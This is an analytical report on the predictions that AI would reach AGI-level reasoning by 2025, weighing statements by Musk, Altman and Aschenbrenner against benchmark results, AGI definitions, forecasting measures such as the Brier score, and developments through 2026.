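# Claims that AI would reason at the level of AGI by 2025: the evidence behind them and how the forecasts turned out

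## What was predicted for 2025, and the terms needed to judge it

In 2024 and early 2025, several leaders of AI companies predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, would arrive by the end of 2025 or soon after. In April 2024, Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would come around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In November 2024, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, what excited him about 2025, and he answered "AGI". *Sam Altman Says the Main Thing He's Excited About Next Year* (Al-Sibai) described his manner as almost flippant.

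By the end of 2024, other people took the prospect seriously, largely because of test results. That December, OpenAI shared early scores for o3, a model that writes out long working before it answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, and added a note about o3 just before publication. He wrote that o3 outperformed many human experts, though not all, on some of the field's hardest tests. It had also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many colleagues had until recently thought out of reach. He also noted that the public had no information about how o3 handled open-ended tasks in the real world. Musk made his prediction before any company had released a model of this kind, so these results can explain why others came to find the date plausible, but not why he chose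 it.

### Terms for the models and their tests

o3 is a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text of its own piece by piece. The pieces are tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Rare words take more tokens than common ones. John D. Cook, in *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), gives the example of two brass instruments: "trumpet" has a token to itself, while "flugelhorn" breaks into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

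Reasoning tokens are the tokens that a model writes as working before its final answer. If someone asks what 18 pens cost at three for £2, a reasoning model first writes that 18 pens make six groups of three and that six times £2 is £12, then gives the answer. Developers train such models to use this working well, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI tells software developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Twenty thousand tokens are roughly 15,000 words, and the reply that follows them may be only one line. OpenAI does not show customers the raw working, but it charges for it as output.

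Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses when it is run, as opposed to when it is trained. OpenAI's customers adjust it with a reasoning effort setting, which on some models ranges from "none" to "max". If a model writes 500 tokens on a question at a low setting and 20,000 at a high one, the output costs forty times as much. Until 2024, developers had improved their models mostly by spending more on training. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the computation used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. More inference compute could also improve the results of an existing model, which gave forecasters a reason to expect progress to speed up.

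A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One example is ARC-AGI-1, the abstract reasoning test in Bengio's note. Each puzzle gives a few examples that follow an unfamiliar rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. Researchers had been attempting these and later ARC puzzles for six years when *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveyed 66 approaches.

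A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix real problems that users have reported in popular Python programs, and each program's own tests are run to see whether the fix works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that language models went from 40% to more than 80% on it in a single year. Near the maximum, small differences in how a benchmark is run can decide the ranking. The research group Epoch AI leaves 16 problems out of its version, which changes a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A shift of that size would hardly matter between systems that score 50% and 60%, but it could reverse the order of systems that score 95% and 97%.

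A score also depends on the harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory during a test. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a harness may let the model open files, run the tests and try again after a failure. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Its article *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare because set-ups differ. A forecast of a score therefore needs to specify the set-up.

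### Three readings of "AGI-level reasoning"

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't specify whose performance AI must match or what counts as a task, and people who discuss AGI settle these points in at least three ways.

On the task reading, AI reasons at the level of AGI if it performs well on cognitive tasks that are clearly stated and have checkable answers, such as exam questions, programming problems and ARC puzzles. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of such tasks, so evidence on this reading is plentiful and easy to get.

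The expert reading is stricter. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described AGI in this sense as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He noted that this leaves out physical work, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

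METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured the gap between these two readings for software work in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a program, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR also had them judge 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of those, and METR scaled the AI results against that figure, so that a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. The study covered only four reviewers and one field, and the gap in law or accountancy could be quite different. But the finding gives a concrete reason not to treat a benchmark score as the share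 of a professional's work that a model can do.

Musk described AGI as "smarter than the smartest human", as quoted in HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024). This sets the level of ability very high but leaves the breadth vague, since nobody is the smartest human at everything. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that level and breadth are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges by breadth and argues that AGI arrived with those early language models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before the large companies took up the term, reserves it for a system that learns from far less text than a person reads. Depending on the definition, the date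 of AGI's arrival can move years earlier or later.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Compared with the expert reading, this definition requires autonomy as well as skill, and better performance than people rather than equal performance. It also covers all valuable work, so nursing and bricklaying count along with programming. It is looser than Musk's standard, because a system could outperform ordinary workers in most occupations while the best person in each was still better. OpenAI has since relied on the definition less. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity but did not define the term.

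A hypothetical system might solve problems in mathematics, law and programming better than most professionals when the problem fits on a page and has a checkable answer, yet lose track of a three-week project on the second day, when the work involves changing instructions and consulting colleagues. It would meet the task reading but not the expert reading, because much of what an engineer or an accountant does at a computer is long and poorly specified. It would also fail OpenAI's charter definition, because it cannot work on its own. Whether it is smarter than anyone is debatable, since it might beat every living person at competition mathematics and still be unable to organise a conference. Two people who had both forecast "AGI by 2025" could therefore agree on every fact about this system and disagree about whether they had been right.

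### How to check a forecast

Forecasters avoid that dispute by setting resolution criteria, the rules for deciding later whether a forecast came true. The forecast "AGI by the end of 2025" has none. "By 31 December 2025, the benchmark's public leaderboard lists an AI system with a score of at least 85%" specifies an event, a date and where to check. However, a system can meet this criterion and still disappoint people who took the benchmark as a sign of some broader ability.

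For a quantity such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a median and an interval. A single forecaster's median is the value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A group's median is the middle forecast, so forecasts of 55, 70, 75, 80 and 95 have a median of 75. An 80% interval is a range that should have an 80% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 10% chance that the value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. If someone forecasts a median score of 75% with an 80% interval from 60% to 90%, and the best system reaches 88%, the median was 13 points too low but the interval contained the result.

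A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about seven in ten events given a 70% chance occur. For forecasts stated as intervals, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of results that land inside them. About 16 of 20 results should land inside 80% intervals, and if only nine do, the forecaster was overconfident. A short list of questions is weak evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten independent results land inside the 80% intervals. Questions about AI in a single year are also seldom independent, since one strong new model can raise many scores at once.

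For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36. Both do worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, who always scores 0.25. If the event happens, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. The 90% forecast is therefore better by 0.15 if the event happens and worse by 0.45 if it does not, so it has the better expected score only if the true probability is above 75%. If the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest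 when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating what they believe.

A forecast that says only "probably" can't be given a Brier score, because the speaker can decide afterwards what probability the word meant. If the predicted event doesn't happen, the score would be 0.30 for a probability of 55% and a worse 0.81 for 90%.

Forecasts about AI in 2025 range from interview remarks of this sort to surveys with written rules. Some forecasters gave probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from the growth of computing power in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. METR fitted a trend to models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a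 stated probability. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, drew on that trend. The project AI Digest and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) ran surveys. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are evidence for claims about AGI rather than forecasts with a deadline.

| Source of the forecast | Date made | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
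| Mathematical Olympiad forecasts | 2021–22 | AI performs at gold-medal level | 2025 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI outpaces many college graduates; later, AGI | 2025–26; 2027 |
| Altman | November 2024 | AGI, as something to look forward to | 2025, by implication |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Benchmark scores and other indicators | End of 2025 |
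| METR trend | March 2025 | Time horizons keep doubling about every seven months | No single date |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI automates coding, then AI research | 2027 |
| LEAP | From 2025 | AI's abilities and effects on society | Several dates, up to 2040 |

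## Musk's and Altman's statements about 2025

### Musk's forecasts, 2020 to 2024

Musk had made a similar prediction in the summer of 2020, in a New York Times interview that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*. He said that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years", which meant by mid-2025. He expected things to get "unstable or weird" by then, but not disastrous. His confidence came from working with AI at Tesla, and he offered no measurement to support it. In 2023 he gave a later date, 2029, for "full" AGI.

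Musk's best-known forecast brought the date forward again. On 8 April 2024, in a live interview on X, he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that his guess was AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up with demand, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024). Musk said that chips had been the bottleneck in 2023, that transformers for the power supply were the bottleneck in 2024, and that electricity would be next. BusinessLIVE's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024) gave the deadline as "next year, or by 2026", which could be read as allowing slightly more time.

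Musk's argument was about hardware. He said that the amount of computing equipment dedicated to AI was growing tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months, and that many software breakthroughs came on top of that. In the little under 21 months left until the end of 2025, the hardware would grow about 50-fold at the yearly rate and about 200-fold at the nine-month rate. Musk did not say how much hardware an AI smarter than any one human would need, so the same growth could have supported a forecast of 2024 or 2028. The total also includes equipment that many companies use for many purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the computation used to train the leading models was growing much more slowly, at fourfold a year, or about elevenfold over the same period.

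Musk also had a commercial interest in the forecast, because he was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion. He said in the same interview that the company was training a new version of its model, Grok. Morris pointed out that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. Musk had said for years that self-driving Teslas would arrive soon, and his original date for SpaceX flights to Mars was 2024. Tesla did release the Cybertruck, though more than two years late, so his record is a better reason to expect delay than to dismiss his predictions.

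In December 2024, Musk again gave the end of 2025 as the deadline, though he could easily have moved it.

### Marcus's offer of a bet

The day after the April interview, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, offered Musk a $1 million bet that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised the offer to $10 million, and Marcus asked Musk whether he would accept in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. A few days later, Marcus reported that Musk had not replied and that Musk's staff had not answered the Wall Street Journal.

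Musk's silence about the $10 million bet is weak evidence of what he believed. Someone who thinks an event more likely than not should expect to gain from an even bet on it, but $10 million is little money to Musk, and he may not have wanted to give a critic publicity.

The terms of the bet show how demanding the forecast was. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so he and Hankejh would have needed only one example of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not to win. Marcus listed tasks that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025, including learning almost any new video game within hours, following the plot of an unfamiliar film, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. He also listed cleaning unfamiliar houses and riding a mountain bike through a forest, but these are mainly physical skills,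 so failing at them would not count against a claim about intellectual work. Marcus conceded that AI might manage some of his tasks by the deadline but did not expect it to manage all of them.

### Altman's answer and his blog post

Altman's first statement about 2025 was his answer "AGI" in the November 2024 interview with Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Futurism, Altman then said that he and his husband were expecting a child, and that this was what he was most excited for "ever, in life".

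Altman's answer can be read as a forecast, since Tan had asked what was to come in 2025 and the child was in fact due that year. It could also be a quip, since Altman's company exists to build AGI and he then gave a serious answer. Within the same few days, he told the podcast host Harry Stebbings that in five years people would say that the AGI moment "came and went", which is consistent with AGI arriving in 2025 or in 2028. A widely shared post on X gave only the first interpretation, stating that Altman "says AGI is coming in 2025".

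Altman made his second statement on 5 January 2025 in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog. He wrote that OpenAI was getting closer to AGI but that it was "still so early". He also wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI believed that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, "may" start work alongside people in 2025 and materially affect what companies produce.

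Altman's sentence about AGI gives no date. The year appears only in his sentence about agents, which contains the word "may". TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two in its headline, applying the year to AGI and replacing "may" with "will". It also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although Altman had described superintelligence as the company's next aim, beyond AGI. The article also reported that Alan Thompson, who keeps an online countdown to AGI, had raised it to 88% complete, partly because of Altman's comments about OpenAI's confidence.

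Other journalists read the post correctly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025) noted that Altman had put no timeline on AGI, and BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* said that AGI would not necessarily come that year. Two weeks after the post, rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Altman replied on X that the company would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Nolan, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, 2025). His reply did not rule out AGI later in 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with a firm forecast that AGI would arrive within the year.

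### Where AI stood at the end of 2025

The most detailed measurement from that time is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include both Marcus and Bengio. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results rise and fall together. It adapts human tests for ten broad abilities from the theory and scores each ability out of 10, so a total of 100% means AGI. Human graders decide whether a model can do each kind of task.

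| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

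The row for on-the-spot reasoning is the most relevant to claims that AI would reason at the level of AGI. It covers new problems that a person cannot solve from habit or memory alone. GPT-4 scored zero. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning, and working out what other people know or believe. It got half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and none for adaptation. One test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player is told only "right" or "wrong" and has to infer the rule.

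The total depends heavily on which abilities count. On the first four rows, which resemble ordinary exams and benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40, or 90%, and GPT-4 scored 45%. On the other six, GPT-5 scored 21 out of 60, or 35%. Someone who followed only exam-style tests could reasonably have thought in 2025 that AGI was close.

GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories matters most for the expert reading. The tasks include recalling an address from earlier in the day and applying a format that colleagues agreed on that week, which office workers do constantly. Developers can work around this by putting notes and documents into the model's prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that doing so is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Even full marks for memory storage, which one could argue for because people use notebooks too, would have raised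 GPT-5 only to 67%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that a single total can mislead, since an AI that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. They also say that a perfect score describes someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of competing definitions of AGI, adds that their definition omits the ability to act autonomously and doesn't make clear whether performing well on request is enough. It still concludes that the systems tested in 2025 did not pass, because the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities. The scores do not cover models released in the last weeks of 2025, but Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October that a score of 100% was unlikely within the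 next year.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego reached the opposite conclusion in a commentary in *Nature* early in 2026. They argued that large language models already had general intelligence by reasonable standards. An article by Erika Johnson for the university describes their three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, for which they could cite an experiment in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that models had reached the first two levels, and that the third could not be a requirement because hardly any humans reach it.

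Their main argument is that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. A person who makes mistakes, misremembers things or knows nothing about most subjects still has general intelligence, so these faults should not disqualify a machine. They also argue that general intelligence does not require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The comparison with human faults is a fair reply to people who expect AGI to be perfect, but it is less convincing against Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask only for what well-educated adults can ordinarily do. A person who could not form new memories would still be intelligent, but could hardly hold down most professional jobs.

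In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that the commentary had changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, which good results on known tests don't establish. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. A model can therefore match people on a test and still be less dependable on the cases that matter. The example does not show that the model lacks general intelligence, since many people are overconfident too.

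In another reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objected that the commentary treated people and language models as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens, which he thinks explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He would accept that a system was AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine, however capable, could meet that condition, because every machine works by some mechanism. His objection concerns how to explain AI's behaviour, so it cannot settle a forecast of AI's capabilities.

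### A question with written rules

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question that avoids some of this dispute, because it set its criteria years earlier. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires one system to meet four criteria:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize
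- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play

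It must also be a single system, not just four specialised programs joined together. It must be able, for instance, to explain its exam answers and report on its progress in the game.

When the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, Metaculus forecasters' median date for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. In another snapshot, the median for Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was November 2027, with a one-in-four chance of a date before 12 December 2025. Musk's date was therefore not unusual, but he attached it to a far higher standard than weak AGI, which required passing four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass.

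The question was still open in 2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters. It could have remained open even if AI was capable of meeting the criteria, because someone has to demonstrate one system on all four, or its developers have to state credibly that it would pass. A company gains little from training its best model on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984. One trader in the prediction market bet against 2025 for similar reasons, citing the game and the single-system rule. The separate Metaculus question on a fully "general AI system" had a median of November 2030.

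### How the statements turned out

Both of Musk's forecasts were wrong by his own standard. At the end of 2025 no AI was vastly smarter than humans, or smarter than any one human across intellectual work. One of that year's leading models could not reliably retain what a user had told it the day before. If "smarter" meant knowing more facts about more subjects than any living person, the 2024 forecast had come true before he made it, since GPT-4, released in 2023, already scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge. Both forecasts also fail on the expert reading. The 2024 forecast does much better on the task reading, because by the end of 2025 AI was doing very well on questions with checkable answers, but Musk had predicted a good deal more than that.

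If Altman's "AGI" was a forecast, whether it came true depends on the definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues would say it did, and that is defensible on the task reading. It was false on the expert reading, the "smarter than anyone" reading and the definition in OpenAI's charter. If it was a quip, it can't be judged as a forecast.

Altman's claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI had no deadline, so nobody could check it at the end of 2025. His sentence about agents could be checked in part. By the middle of 2025, companies were selling agents that wrote and tested software, and customers were using them, so the "first" agents had arguably joined the workforce. There is less evidence that agents materially changed what companies produced. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which only a minority of firms reported economically meaningful returns from using AI. The study covers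 AI in general, and agents could still have made a large difference at some of those firms, but it suggests that any such change was far from typical. Because Altman wrote "may", neither result would have proved his sentence false.

### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that in a couple of years people might look back and decide that AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a stake in the claim.

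Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports the views of two Australian researchers on whether Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the standards themselves. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She argued that nobody can establish that Astra is AGI without a stable definition, an objection that applies equally to claims that it isn't.

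Astra's test results were uneven. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists a score of 98% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete multi-step business tasks across several applications. The mathematics score is strong evidence on the task reading, but Astra failed most of the AutomationBench tasks, which are closer to what a professional does at a computer. Astra also solved nearly all of the ARC Prize Foundation's latest puzzles. The foundation called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

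If Brockman and Huang were right, a forecast of AGI for the end of 2025 was only about eight months early. That would be impressive, given that the older version of the Metaculus question cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2040. People who thought 2025 absurd should also admit that AI had improved enormously since Musk's interview.

But this defence fails because "AGI" did not mean the same thing in September 2026 as in the forecasts. Musk had predicted AI smarter than any one human. Brockman talked about an era, and stressed how fast Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. In January 2025 Altman was confident about building AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but by September 2026 he had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The Metaculus question changed in the opposite direction. Its title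 went from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI", which suggests that four tests that once seemed enough for AGI had come to look too easy.

Under the standard that Chen and colleagues use, AI had general intelligence before 2026 began, so Astra did not bring it about. Under Musk's standard, AGI had not arrived by the summer of 2026. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus counted at most two of ten expert-level tasks that AI could do that July, although he had bet money on the same list. OpenAI did not show at the launch that Astra met the charter's definition, and the 41.4% on business tasks gives some reason to doubt that it did. The Metaculus question could still resolve to a date in September 2026, because its rules use the day a qualifying system was first described in public. Unless it does, none of these standards dates AGI to Astra's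 launch, and the launch is poor evidence that Musk and Altman were off by only eight months.

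## Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness": extrapolating from compute to general reasoning

Musk's argument about hardware gave only a growth rate. In June 2024, two months after his interview, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that tried to derive a date for AGI from the growth of computing power. In the introduction, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that by 2025/26 "these machines will outpace many college graduates." The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, begins with the bolder claim that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible."

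Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer", and he expected it to automate basically every job that people can do remotely. This definition is stricter than the expert reading, because a system that matches experts at most tasks does not meet it if a person has to do the rest. He said that robotics might take longer and that medicine and law might be slow to adopt AI.

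The phrase "strikingly plausible" gives no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score. Later in the chapter Aschenbrenner writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and soon afterwards that "the error bars are large". He had a financial interest in the subject, having founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios (2024) noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. Axios also noted that the essay relied on a good deal of speculation but was a useful synthesis of what people in Silicon Valley were saying.

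### The argument and its arithmetic

Aschenbrenner tracks the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If a company finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation for the same performance, its effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware. He measures this growth in orders of magnitude. One order is a tenfold increase, and half an order is about 3.2-fold. Because computation and efficiency are multiplied, the orders of magnitude gained from each can be added together.

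Aschenbrenner's first premise is that the computation used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, as it had for a decade and a half. The second is that better algorithms add about another half an order of magnitude a year. He based that rate on image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and on Epoch AI's estimate that language models had become about four orders of magnitude more efficient in eight years. The third is that developers will keep "unhobbling" models, his word for removing obstacles that stop a model from using what it has already learned. Finally, he assumes that another increase of similar size will bring a similar jump in ability. He compared GPT-2 in 2019 roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size would produce models as capable as people with PhDs.

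| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner's range to the end of 2027 | Four years at the trend rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2 |
| **Effective compute** | **4.5–6** | **3–6** | **4** |

Four years at the trend rate give a 10,000-fold increase, but Aschenbrenner's best guess is about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. Most of the difference arises because the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is nearly five years, which gives about 56,000-fold at one order of magnitude a year. He also thought companies might spend enough on data centres to exceed the trend. Without either the extra months or the extra spending, the second jump would be smaller than even the lowest estimate of the first.

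By the same calculation, effective compute at the end of 2025 would be about 600 times GPT-4's. Aschenbrenner does not derive the forecast about college graduates from this or any other number. The college-graduate level seems to be a point partway up the scale from high-school student to PhD.

### Did training compute grow as predicted?

An analyst who audited the essay's figures in June 2025 started from an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic. On Aschenbrenner's trend, the figure *t* years later should be:

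Training compute = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5*t*)

xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 orders above this line. Claude Opus 4 was about 0.24 below it, and GPT-4.5 was also below. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, was 0.76 below, with less than a fifth of the predicted computation. The auditor judged the trend plausible, but most of these estimates are speculative. They also leave out OpenAI's reasoning models, for which no estimate existed, although those models matter most to a forecast about reasoning.

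Investment in 2025 kept pace with Aschenbrenner's forecast. His path implied about $300 billion worldwide, and four American companies alone planned about $320 billion of capital spending, much of it for AI. But companies did not put all the hardware they bought into one model, and the largest known training runs used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, when his path called for about 300,000.

A later disclosure is harder to reconcile with the trend. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Aschenbrenner's line passes 5 × 10²⁶ at the start of 2026 and reaches about 1.7 × 10²⁷ by the end. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, and Aschenbrenner never meant the line to describe smaller ones. Still, the models below 10²⁶ FLOP were far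 more capable than GPT-4 with at most about five times its training compute, so most of the gain came from something other than larger training runs.

Further growth depends partly on revenue. Aschenbrenner expected a leading company's AI revenue to double every six months and reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. A reviewer who checked the essay in March 2026 called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because revenue was only $60 billion a year by the most generous count. A reader replied that mid-2026 had not yet come. The reader had a point, because at that doubling rate revenue only had to be about $71 billion at the end of March to reach $100 billion at the end of June, so $60 billion was about six weeks behind. OpenAI's own revenue, then a little over $25 billion a year, was about nine months behind.

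### Did algorithms improve as fast?

The audit's estimate of algorithmic progress uses the wrong time span. The auditor combined published savings from better optimisers, better data and designs that activate only part of a model at a time, and got a gain of between 3.5-fold and 10-fold since GPT-4. He or she spread this gain over 15 months, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year and fits Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order. But the audit came 27 months after GPT-4's release. Over 27 months, the same gain is 0.24 to 0.44 orders a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's rate.

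A direct experiment gave a similar result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 in six years, or 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, whereas half an order of magnitude a year would have given a factor of 1,000.

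Both estimates probably understate what the leading companies achieved, because they rely on published methods and the companies keep their best ones secret. Patel and Han also used about two million times less computation than GPT-4's training, and some improvements save more at larger scale. Still, their result suggests that "algorithmic efficiency" is a misleading name for gains that come largely from choosing better text.

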